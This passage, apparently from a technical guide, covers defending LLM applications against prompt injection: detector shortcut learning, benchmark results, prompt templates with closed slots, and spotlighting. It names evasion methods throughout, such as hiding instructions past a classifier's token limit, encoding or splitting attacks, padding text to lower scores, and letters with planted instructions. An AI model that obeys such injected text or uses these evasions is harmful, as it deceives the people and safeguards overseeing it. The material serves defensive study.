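Legal classifiers have similar problems. According to *Knowledge is Power* (2022), Legal-BERT, an encoder used to predict verdicts, had linked an opening square bracket to violations of five articles of law. Removing the bracket could change the predicted verdict. General safety models also perform unevenly on specialised risks. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), the F1 of Amazon's Bedrock guardrail ranged from 0.35 to 0.94 across 15 risk categories from one financial policy document.

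The findings apply least to classifiers that only identify a message's topic. The word "landlord" is good evidence that a question is about law, whereas "instructions" is poor evidence of an attack. Distinguishing requests for advice from requests for information is more like detecting injection, because both kinds of request use mostly the same words. Unlike most customers who ask about bonds, though, attackers deliberately change the form of their messages.

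### Shortcut learning

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels on the examples. To match them, the classifier can use any feature that reliably accompanies a label, even one unrelated to what the developer wants to detect. Researchers call reliance on these unrelated features shortcut learning.

Suppose the bank takes its examples of investment questions from e-mails to wealth managers and its other examples from the card helpline's chat. A classifier can separate them by the greeting and signature. If the bank sets aside a random tenth of the data for testing, these cues also work on the test data, and the score is nearly perfect. They stop working when a customer asks about funds in the chat.

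In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates scores. The data came from 17 sources. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the source. A classifier trained to name the source was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin trained attack detectors on the internal activations of four LLMs. The detector for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same sources, but 0.912 when Fomin left each source out of training in turn and tested on it. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, didn't eliminate the drop. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because removing the 14 features that Fomin identified as shortcuts barely changed the result.

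A classifier can do well on some tests without reading the text. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) gave a simple classifier seven numbers about an agent's conversation, such as the number of messages and the length of the latest tool output. Using only these numbers, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test for injection detectors.

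Relying on single words is the easiest shortcut to demonstrate. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, then removed those words and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Flagged after removing the words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
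| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words caused most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and more than half of ProtectAI's. They made almost no difference to Deepset's detector, which flagged nearly everything with or without them, so it must have been responding to something else.

### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench, released in September 2026, to expose failures that an ordinary test hides. Its main part has 35,000 prompts for training, tuning and testing, just over half of them injections. All paraphrases of one original stay in the same part, so a detector can't score well just by recognising a reworded training example. There are also five stress sets:

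- 1,472 hard-benign prompts, which discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour without attacking anything. Of these, 872 come from public collections of chatbot prompts, filtered by topic, and Shire and Kim's project wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks.
- 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them injections phrased in the vocabulary of the field.
- 1,998 prompts in unusual formats. Some are wrapped in JSON, a data format, some are padded with other text, and some begin with what looks like an official instruction.
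- 405 attacks with altered characters.
- 2,297 prompts in which rare kinds of attack appear about as often as common ones.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on this data, five times each with different random seeds. They also ran two ready-made injection detectors and two general safety models without modifying them.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public hard-benign prompts blocked | Purpose-written hard-benign prompts blocked |
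|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI, ready-made | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI, ready-made | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, general safety | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, general safety | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1 and wrongly blocked only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it blocked nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public sources. ProtectAI's detector blocked far fewer of those security-related prompts but missed 14% of the attacks in the ordinary test. The two general safety models missed more than half of those attacks.

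Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking no more than 10% of the public hard-benign prompts in any of the five training runs. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

The detectors fail because they score some harmless prompts as high as real attacks, so a threshold that admits those prompts admits attacks too. In one DeBERTa-v3 run, 32.1% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.9 or more and 62.8% scored 0.1 or less. Recalibrating the scores made them better estimates of probability but didn't change their order or the false-positive rate.

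Some false alarms would occur even without shortcut learning, because people who write about attacks use the same words as attackers. The regex baseline isn't trained, so it can't learn shortcuts, yet it flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts. In the ordinary test, it caught only 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The word-count model also gave this vocabulary strong weight as evidence of an attack, including "disregard", "internal", "guidelines" and "hidden". It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would protect a legal research tool from hijacking.

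Phrasing, as well as vocabulary, can trigger false positives. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 59.1% of the public hard-benign prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 24.7% of the others.

These rates don't predict how often a deployed detector will block legitimate messages, because the stress set contains only difficult ones. An application's overall rate depends on how common such messages are:

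overall false-positive rate = (hard-benign share × hard-benign rate) + (ordinary share × ordinary rate)

If 2% of the bank's legitimate messages are about security, DeBERTa-v3 would wrongly flag about 1.8% of all legitimate messages (0.02 × 31.4% + 0.98 × 1.2%). For a security team's assistant, where half the legitimate messages are about security, it would wrongly flag about 16%. A detector that is acceptable for the bank's customers might therefore be useless for its fraud department.

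### Legal and financial text

Distribution shift means that the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from those it was trained on. A new subject is one example. On the 250 harmless texts in each field, Shire and Kim's DistilBERT and word-count detectors had these results:

| Field | DistilBERT, harmless texts blocked | DistilBERT, attacks caught | Word counts, harmless texts blocked | Word counts, attacks caught |
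|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Financial | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Programming | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT's figure for the legal texts is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points across the five training runs. The word-count model gives the same result every time, so its 25.2% is stronger evidence that something in the legal texts triggers false alarms. But those texts are cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and few customers write in that style, so the result is much more relevant to an assistant that summarises judgments than to one that answers tenants' questions.

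DistilBERT had the opposite problem on programming text, where it missed more than half the attacks but rarely blocked harmless code. A single average over the four fields would hide both problems.

Not every new subject causes this much trouble. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small safety model trained on data that left out four risk topics. The model still recognised most unsafe prompts on those topics, and the only notable drop was to 62.2% on copyright violations. Intent classifiers can also handle requests close to the edge of their permitted range. The one in *Agentic Clustering* (2026) correctly rejected 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, a public dataset of requests to an assistant, and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 permitted ones. Some of those errors were faults in the test, such as five requests to change the name on a credit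 card account that were labelled as requests to change a PIN.

### What more training examples can fix

One possible remedy for false alarms is to train the classifier on additional harmless prompts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts, written for this purpose, and retrained their two encoders.

| Hard-benign prompts blocked | DeBERTa-v3 before | DeBERTa-v3 after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
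|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public sources | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same way. They did not measurably help DeBERTa-v3 on prompts from public sources, and DistilBERT's improvement there was too inconsistent across the five runs to rely on. Adding 419 examples instead of 100 made no clear difference either. A developer who wrote both the extra training examples and the test would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

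Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples from the public sources. The bank's equivalent would be to collect real messages that the filter wrongly blocked, check them by hand and train on some of them. It would then have to test on others, preferably from a later month or a different part of the business.

Some newer models do much better on hard-benign prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject, the set of harmless messages with suspicious vocabulary. Another model, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of the messages with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. These results show that suspicious words don't have to trigger a false alarm, but they don't show how the models would do on the public prompts in PIDS-Bench, because the NotInject messages were generated around a list of trigger words.

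A classifier can score perfectly on a random test split and still miss types of attack that were absent from its training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts and placed both harmless and hostile instructions inside and outside quoted documents, so that a detector couldn't rely on position. The detector was 100% accurate when trained and tested on a random split of these prompts. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training (encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labelling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%. The detector still caught every attack of the two types in the test that it had seen in training, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

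Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to a detector's training data raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two attack types plus harmless prompts. Using more of the original training data, or a larger model, had no comparable effect. However, Akhi also tested the detector on encoded text that contained only harmless instructions, and the share it correctly admitted fell from 92.0% to 9.3% after the examples were added. All the encoded examples in its training data were attacks, so it had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack. For a programming assistant, blocking this much harmless encoded text would be worse than the original gap in detection.

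Further training can also make a classifier worse on inputs it used to handle correctly. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that when Prompt Guard 2 was fine-tuned, its false-positive rate on Wikipedia text rose from zero to 47% over successive passes through the training data. Developers should therefore rerun the old tests on ordinary traffic after every update, even one meant only to detect a new kind of attack.

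In an October study, Kale and Vishwanath tried to remove the shortcuts by matching harmless examples to attacks. They used AgentDojo, a simulated set of banking, office, messaging and travel applications in which an agent reads documents that may contain injections. For each attack of one kind, they added two harmless examples to the training data: the same step of the same task without the injection, and a version of that step with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The second example teaches the classifier that the formatting alone isn't enough to identify an attack. They also added some attacks without the formatting.

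With this data, a simple word-count classifier flagged 4% of innocent look-alikes instead of 81%, and 8% of the uninjected documents instead of 51%. But it caught 85% of attacks written as plain requests, down from 92%. The model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the data.

A threshold set on one application may not work on another. When Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on two applications and tested it on two others, it stopped only 38% of successful attacks at the threshold set on the training applications. After they reset the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal documents, the classifier stopped 87%. It could still rank attacks above most harmless text, but all its scores had shifted.

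Resetting a threshold this way requires no examples of attacks. The bank could choose a separate threshold for each application by scoring a few weeks of its ordinary messages. The 87% may be somewhat too high, because all the look-alikes and most of the attack formats came from one benchmark, but it is still good evidence against copying a threshold from one application to another.

These studies agree that added examples help with inputs that resemble them but can create a new shortcut if only one label has examples of a given form. Each added attack therefore needs a harmless counterpart in the same form, like the paired financial queries that Dou and colleagues wrote.

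### Inputs longer than the classifier reads

Akhi's detector and Shire and Kim's DistilBERT, like Dey's encoder, process only the start of a long text. Both stop at 256 tokens, roughly 190 English words, so an attacker can evade them by putting the hostile instruction after that point.

Truncation can do the most harm to sensitive documents, which may be longer than others. In the cleaned set of diplomatic cables, the median length was 276 words for sensitive documents and 64 for the others. Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, therefore built a system that reads both the beginning and the end of each document. It found 92.0% of the sensitive cables, compared with 86.7% for a single encoder that read only the beginning, but most of the improvement came from combining two different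 encoders rather than from the extra text. Reading the beginning and end also suits diplomatic cables, which tend to open with the subject and close with an assessment, but it could miss the sensitive part of a spreadsheet or a customer's letter, which may be in the middle.

A more general solution is to divide the text into overlapping pieces, classify each one and act on the highest score. The overlap keeps an instruction from being cut in half at a boundary. This covers the whole document, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm, so the developer needs to set the threshold using whole documents rather than single pieces.

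### Requests spread over several turns

The detectors in PIDS-Bench classify one message at a time, so they share the weakness of any filter that doesn't receive the earlier turns. Giving the classifier the whole conversation supplies the missing context, but a long conversation may exceed the input limit, and a classifier trained on single messages wasn't trained on this kind of text. If the developer trains it on conversations instead, it may learn where attacks usually occur. Kale and Vishwanath found this in detectors that read an agent's internal activations at each step. In runs with no injection, detectors trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the steps where an attack had occurred in another run of the same task. Training with matched harmless examples reduced this to 17%.

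The same thing can happen to an LLM trained to resist injection. In one of Li, Yu and colleagues' experiments, such a model refused 6% of harmless exam questions when they came first in a prompt and 90% when they came second. The version without this training refused 0.5% and 4%. Injected instructions often come after the legitimate task in training data, and the model had apparently learned to treat later text as suspect.

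A developer can reduce these risks by training on complete harmless conversations of every length, including ones that resemble attack conversations up to the final message. When a conversation is too long, the application can pass the classifier the latest turns and a short record of facts that matter to the policy, such as whether the customer has described their savings. If an LLM writes that record, the classifier will be working from any mistakes the LLM makes.

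### Classifiers that can themselves be instructed

An LLM used as a classifier is sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four different prompts for the same job. The prompt with the lowest detection rate caught 11% of indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. The one with the highest caught 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. That prompt told the model to act as a security analyst, and it flagged 91.1% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset. A published score for an LLM classifier therefore applies only to the prompt that was tested, and the classifier should be retested after even a small edit to the prompt.

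The text being checked can also influence the classifier's verdict, because it is part of the same input as the policy. Cloudflare's example of an address followed by a claim that it wasn't personal data is a mild case. A message may also claim that a reviewer has already approved it, or include instructions to the classifier. Restricting the output to a fixed list of labels makes it easier for software to process, but an attacker only needs the model to choose the wrong label.

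A trained encoder only turns text into scores, so it has no instructions for an attacker to override. This is one reason Corll wants the first check to be a model that can't be prompted. An attacker can still lower an encoder's score by adding words that are common in harmless training examples, which exploits a shortcut the encoder learned in training. The bank can test for both weaknesses by taking messages that its classifier already blocks, adding either a claim about the correct label or a paragraph of ordinary banking text, and counting how many verdicts change.

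## How is a prompt built only from approved parts?

With whitelisted prompt segmentation, the bank writes the text itself, and the customer's request only determines which approved segments go into the prompt and which values fill their slots. Regex filters and classifiers instead check text that someone else has written.

### Kinds of part

| Part | Example at the bank | What the application checks | Possible values |
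|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | "Explain the fees on this account in plain English." | The text matches the approved version | 1 |
| Slot with listed values | Type of account | The value is on the list | 5 |
| Typed slot | A date in 2026 | The value is a real date in that year | 365 |
| Database reference | A transaction number | The record exists and this customer may see it | One per record, but a record can contain any text |
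| Free-text slot | "Describe your problem" | At most the length and the characters used | Practically unlimited |

Listed and typed slots are closed, because the developer can state in advance every value they accept. A typed slot can still accept many values, such as the million possible amounts between £0.01 and £10,000.

The application should never copy the sender's characters into a closed slot. If the request gives the account as "student", the application uses that word only to look up the bank's wording for the account. It converts a date into a year, month and day, then writes the date from those three numbers. Some date parsers ignore extra text after a valid date, so an application that inserted the original string would let the extra text into the prompt.

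Programmers often use "typed" in a weaker sense. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to replace the variables in a prompt with typed function parameters or validated inputs. In its sample code for this, the customer's name and issue both have the type "string", which accepts any text, so both are free-text slots.

### The assembly algorithm

The bank keeps its templates in a registry, a store that records each template's identifier, its version and a hash of its text. A request names a template and supplies values:

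`{"template": "explain-fees", "version": 7, "account": "student", "month": "2026-03", "format": "table"}`

The application then builds the prompt in six steps:

1. **Receive** the identifier, version and values. Refuse the request if it contains anything else, such as a ready-made message for the model.
2. **Check the template.** Confirm that the registry lists this version as approved and that this user may use it. Compute the hash of the stored text and compare it with the hash recorded at approval.
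3. **Validate the values.** Refuse the request if a value is missing, unknown or not permitted in combination with the others.
4. **Render** the prompt by putting the bank's wording for each value into its slot. Do this in one pass, so that the application doesn't treat anything inside an inserted value as another slot.
5. **Log** the user, template, version and values.
6. **Send** the prompt to the model version that the bank tested.

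Every step is ordinary code. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, argues that this is essential because a component whose behaviour varies can't be a trustworthy control on another such component. Madatha's system manages the instruction files of coding assistants. Before installing a file, it checks the file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. It also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changes to old entries can be detected.

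The hash check only protects against people who can change a template but not the recorded hash, so the bank needs to keep the two under separate control. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, instead attaches to each prompt a hash computed from its origin, content and metadata. An application can reject a prompt that fails the check and log the whole request for investigation. The check can confirm that nobody altered the prompt in transit, but not that the original wording was harmless.

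In the prompt registry described in MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles*, nobody can edit a version after creating it, but an application can load a prompt through an alias such as "production", which staff can point to another version. Databricks' *Use prompts in deployed applications* recommends aliases because they allow updates without redeploying the application. The security risk is that whoever can move the alias can change what the model receives. The reserved alias "latest" is riskier still, because anyone who creates a new version puts it live immediately.

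OpenAI, by contrast, has scheduled its hosted store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. It now tells developers to keep prompts in the application's code, where colleagues review each change and automated tests run before release. A bank would probably prefer this arrangement for templates that seldom change. If it uses a registry instead, only the reviewers should be able to move an alias.

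### What gateways enforce

Several gateways can build prompts from templates but may not require them by default. Kong's *AI Prompt Template Policy* explains that requests that don't use a template still reach the model unless the administrator sets `allow_untemplated_requests` to false, which makes the gateway refuse them with an error. The plugin described in Cloud APIM's *Prompt templating* replaces the caller's messages with the rendered template, but the administrator also has to disable a setting that lets callers bypass the template by sending their own messages.

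Even compulsory templates restrict very little if their slots accept free text. Kong's *Provide AI prompt templates for end users* sets up five templates and blocks all other requests. One template contains an instruction to answer clearly, then "Answer the following question:" and a slot. Asking what Pythagoras' theorem means fails as an ordinary message but succeeds if the caller puts the question in the slot.

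A free-text slot can also be in the system message, which carries more authority than the caller's own messages. In an example from Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-template*, the system message is "Answer in" followed by a slot called "complexity". The example fills the slot with "brief", but the plugin's documented settings include no way to list the permitted values, so callers can write part of the system message. An application using these gateways has to validate the values itself before passing them on.

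### Worked example: 720 possible prompts

Suppose the bank writes four templates about its accounts. They explain the fees, explain the interest, list the conditions, and describe what changed since the previous month. Each has a slot for one of five account types, one of the twelve months of 2026 and one of three formats. The application adds the bank's own published terms for that account and month. The number of possible prompts is the product of the slot sizes, added up over the templates:

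4 templates × (5 accounts × 12 months × 3 formats) = 720 prompts

The bank can test them all before release. Yashwant and colleagues put a typical LLM call at nine seconds, so testing each one once takes just under two hours.

Testing a prompt once isn't enough, because it can produce different answers on different runs. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the attack success rate for one group of prompts still varied by up to six percentage points across three runs. If a prompt produces a bad answer 5% of the time, ten test runs have a 60% chance of missing it.

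Testing every prompt becomes impractical when slots accept many values. Replacing the month with a date gives 21,900 prompts, and adding the amount slot to the original templates gives 720 million. The bank would then test the smallest and largest permitted amounts, some unusual ones and a random sample. A free-text slot limited to twenty characters, each a lower-case letter or a space, has more than 10^28 possible values.

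The design guarantees that the model receives only the 720 possible prompts through this application, provided that the checking code is correct, nobody has tampered with the registry, and the application has no other route to the model. The guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or number of attempts. The design also serves all three purposes of an input filter, because a customer has nowhere to type a hostile instruction, a card number or a question about a divorce settlement.

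The design doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model can still misread the table of fees or invent a condition. In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, gives this risk as a reason for not using an LLM in Erica, its customer assistant. He says that being wrong even 2% of the time is unacceptable when telling a customer something.

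If the bank knows all 720 prompts in advance, it can also generate the answers in advance, have staff correct them and store the approved versions, so no model has to run while the customer waits. Erica works from more than 700 prepared responses, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). Bank of America's wealth-management staff have a version with about 10,000 answers, and American Banker reports that its team is testing generative AI to draft answers for a person to approve. A live model becomes more useful when the prompt needs data that differs for each customer, such as recent transactions, but the bank can then no longer test every complete prompt.

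### Letting customers use their own words

A menu is the simplest way to choose a template, but customers may not know which heading covers their question. The bank can instead let them type a question and use a classifier or an LLM to choose the template and slot values. For the question "How much do you charge students for going overdrawn in March?", this selector returns only "explain-fees, student, 2026-03, short". The application validates these values like any others, and the answering model receives the approved prompt without the customer's words.

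Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. They compare the LLM to a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one branch from a fixed list. The branches can be templated actions, such as a database query with placeholders for the LLM to fill. If another model then writes the reply, the application first removes the customer's message so that it can't influence the wording. The application also removes earlier messages in the conversation, because sending them as history would still pass the customer's words to the answering model.

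An attacker can still manipulate the selector, but only into choosing another approved prompt. At the bank, that gains the attacker nothing, since any customer could have picked the same prompt from the menu. But if some templates are for staff only, or if a slot identifies a customer, the application must check permissions after the selector has chosen. That check must use the logged-in user's identity, never one that the selector took from the message.

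Selecting a template also deals with a weakness of topic filters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine a permitted question with a prohibited one, and a filter that makes a single decision may admit the whole message because part of it is relevant. A selector replaces the whole message with an approved prompt for the part it recognised. This also removes legitimate details. A customer who writes "I was in hospital in March, so could you waive the overdraft fee?" may get only an explanation of the fee.

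The main new kind of error is a wrong choice, and how often it happens depends on the classifier. The application can reduce the harm by showing the customer what it chose, for example "Student account fees, March 2026", before it answers. Erica uses a version of this. American Banker reports that about 40% of the time, customers begin by typing a question and then pick the closest match from a list of common questions. If none fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers to connect the customer with a person. For a payment, it fills in the recipient, amount and account from the customer's sentence, and the customer confirms them.

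The selector can also handle a whole conversation. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Rasa, which sells software for building chatbots. An LLM translates what the customer says into commands in a small formal language, and fixed business logic carries them out. In the paper's experiments, the system needed much less development work than a chatbot that assigns messages to intents, and it handled dialogues that were extremely difficult for such chatbots. This is good evidence that a fixed set of actions doesn't require stilted conversation, though Rasa has a commercial interest in the result.

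Other designs leave more freedom in the prompt. *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm* (2025) proposes PromptShield, which replaces the user's prompt with one based on a stored template that an expert wrote. In *Structured Prompt Language* (2026), software translates a free-form request into a script with a formal grammar, and a developer can inspect the full plan before any model runs. But the grammar accepts arbitrary text inside some of its elements, such as the body of a function, so a grammatically valid script can still contain a hostile instruction.

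### Comparison with prepared statements

A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, is the standard protection against SQL injection. Willison (2025) argues that a security fix should work every time a developer applies it correctly, as parameterised queries do, and that a fix that worked 99% of the time would not keep databases safe.

A prompt template with closed slots can meet that standard, but for a different reason. A closed slot keeps hostile text out, while a prepared statement accepts it as a value that the engine never interprets as a command.

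| | Prepared statement | Prompt with closed slots | Prompt with a free-text slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the structure? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Can a user's value contain hostile text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What happens to hostile text? | The database stores or compares it as data | The application refuses it | The model may follow it |

Closed slots are closer to the way a careful developer lets users choose a database table. A prepared statement can't take a table name as a parameter, because the name is part of the query's structure, so the developer has the program pick the name from a fixed list. Every part of a prompt can affect how the model interprets the rest, so every slot needs the same treatment.

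A prompt template stops working like a database's prepared statement once a slot takes free text. *StruQ* (2024) proposes an LLM interface modelled on prepared statements, with the instructions and the data as separate inputs. But a model has to learn that separation in training, whereas a database engine enforces it.

Escaping, which rewrites characters that have a special meaning in some format, doesn't restore the analogy. According to Kong's documentation, its plugin escapes JSON control characters, "preventing arbitrary prompt injection". This can stop a value from breaking out of its field and adding another message to the request, but it doesn't change the meaning of the words in the field, which the model still reads. Escaping designed for web pages has the same limitation. In tests reported in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, it reduced the success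 rate of hijacking attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, only from 97% to 91%.

### Failures that remain with closed slots

Values that are acceptable separately can be unsafe in combination. If the bank's children's account has no overdraft, a prompt asking for its overdraft fees assumes something false, and the model may invent a figure. Testing all the prompts would catch this, and the application can then approve combinations instead of separate values.

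Testing prompts one at a time can't catch harm that comes from several requests together. Suppose a staff assistant has an approved template for a department's average salary each month. In February, nine people earn an average of £40,000. One person joins in March, and the average rises to £41,000. Anyone who asks for both months can work out that the newcomer earns £50,000 (10 × £41,000 − 9 × £40,000). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with actions. An agent that may only find and move files can still find a sensitive file and move it to a public drive. The bank has to look for such sequences when it decides which templates to approve for the same user.

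**Outdated templates.** A hash shows that a template hasn't changed since approval, but the facts in it may have. If the fixed text mentions a £15 fee, it will be wrong as soon as the fee changes, so figures belong in a database that the template refers to. Withdrawing a bad template also takes time. According to Microsoft's documentation for MLflow, applications keep a prompt loaded through an alias for 60 seconds by default, but keep a fixed version indefinitely. An application that names version 7 will therefore keep using it until someone changes the application or makes its approval check reject that version. A template can also become outdated when the provider replaces the model, because the earlier tests no longer apply.

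Neglect of this kind may be common. Madatha examined 6,145 instruction files for coding assistants in public software projects and found that 58% had never been revised after they were first saved. Some of the files were new, but even adjusted for age, their revision rate was lower than that of the automated workflows in the same projects (0.4 changes a month compared with 0.6). About a tenth were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, so a correction to the original would not automatically reach them. These files are not bank templates, and templates in a registry with named owners should be better maintained.

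A database reference is a closed slot only if the bank controls every field that it brings into the prompt. A customer may ask for a summary of March's payments using only closed slots, but the application then adds the payment records to the prompt. Anyone who sends the customer a penny can write the reference text on that payment, and the bank didn't write the shop names or the customer's display name either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise treating a database as an insecure source if outsiders can change its contents.

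The model often doesn't need the outside text. The application can give it the amount, the date and the bank's own category for the shop, without the reference. If the reply has to name the shop, the application can put a numbered label in the prompt and replace it with the name afterwards, as it can with confidential data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar method for keeping untrusted values away from an LLM. If the model has to interpret the reference, for instance to explain what a payment was for, the prompt has a free-text slot and the bank needs other protection.

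### Requests that no template covers

Like any strict allowlist, closed slots block legitimate requests that the developers didn't foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff of the action-selector pattern. They conclude that the pattern would remove most of the benefit of using an LLM in an assistant that finds and sorts files, because developers would have to write commands for most of the work in advance.

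The loss seems smaller where people ask the same things repeatedly. Bank of America reports that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need, although it doesn't explain how it measured this. The bank's corporate assistant, CashPro Chat, resolves about 43% of inquiries without human help, according to American Banker. Its users are companies making wire transfers and managing many accounts, so their questions are probably more varied. The two percentages may also measure different things. Neither assistant's results show what would happen if the same customers could put free text into an LLM's prompt.

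Keeping good coverage of customers' questions takes continual work. Bank of America says it made more than 75,000 updates to Erica between its launch in 2018 and August 2025, or nearly 30 a day. A smaller bank could start with templates for the most common questions, send everything else to staff, and use the log of unmatched requests to decide which templates to write next.

NatWest, a British bank, offers some evidence that customers are less satisfied with prepared answers. Its older assistant, Cora, directed customers to existing pages, while Cora+ uses generative AI to write an answer from the bank's information. NatWest Group's *NatWest & OpenAI collaborate to accelerate cutting-edge AI transformation* reports a 150% improvement in satisfaction and fewer cases in which staff had to step in. IBM's *AI-led answers, empathy-led service*, a case study by the company that helped build Cora+,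 gives a more cautious figure of "up to 150%" for some questions. Customers could ask questions in both versions, so the gain is evidence against sending people to fixed pages, not against closed slots. An LLM could still write the answer after a selector chose an approved template and the relevant documents.

Bank of America has also begun to use generative AI in customer service, but with an employee between the model and the customer. In July 2026, it added generative AI to EricaAssist, which guides more than 18,000 staff while they help clients (Bank of America, 2026). The bank says EricaAssist shortens the average call by nearly a minute. Employees can handle requests that no template covers and disregard poor suggestions, so this arrangement avoids much of the rigidity of closed slots, but the bank has to pay someone to handle every conversation.

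## What happens when an approved template must carry free text?

Suppose the bank approves a template that tells the model to summarise a customer's letter in three sentences for a member of staff. Reviewers have checked every fixed word, but the prompt ends with a slot for the letter. The letter may contain an instruction telling the model, for example, to state in the summary that the bank has agreed to a refund.

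The letter makes the number of possible prompts practically unlimited, so the bank can no longer test every prompt, as it could with closed slots. Testing a sample works fairly well for a slot that takes an amount, because a model that handles £51.20 will probably handle £51.30. It works badly for letters, because one added sentence can change what the model does, and an attacker can write a letter unlike any in the sample.

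A letter can also contain a card number or a question about a divorce settlement, so the template no longer keeps out confidential data or off-topic requests. The bank can screen letters with a detector, but some hostile letters will get past it.

Separating instructions from data is especially hard here because ordinary letters are full of requests. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that a request to transfer fifty dollars can be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it comes from a document. They also describe accidental injections, in which a model acts on text meant for a human reader. For example, a customer who writes "Please send a copy of this to my accountant" is not attacking the bank, but a model with an e-mail tool might send the copy.

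### Marking or encoding the slot

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, proposed changing the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. They call this spotlighting and tested three forms:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before the text and another after it.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, usually in place of the spaces.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a format such as Base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

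In each case, the system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the text.

For the test, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing an injection that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without a defence, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

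These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest models tested date from June 2023 and the attack was very simple. The scoring also suits the bank's problem poorly. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failure. A letter that adds one false sentence to an otherwise good summary could seriously harm the bank, but it would also have counted as a failed attack.

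Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them a lot, although GPT-4 performed well on most tasks. Base64 also makes a text about a third longer, and the application has to run any regex filter or classifier before it encodes the letter.

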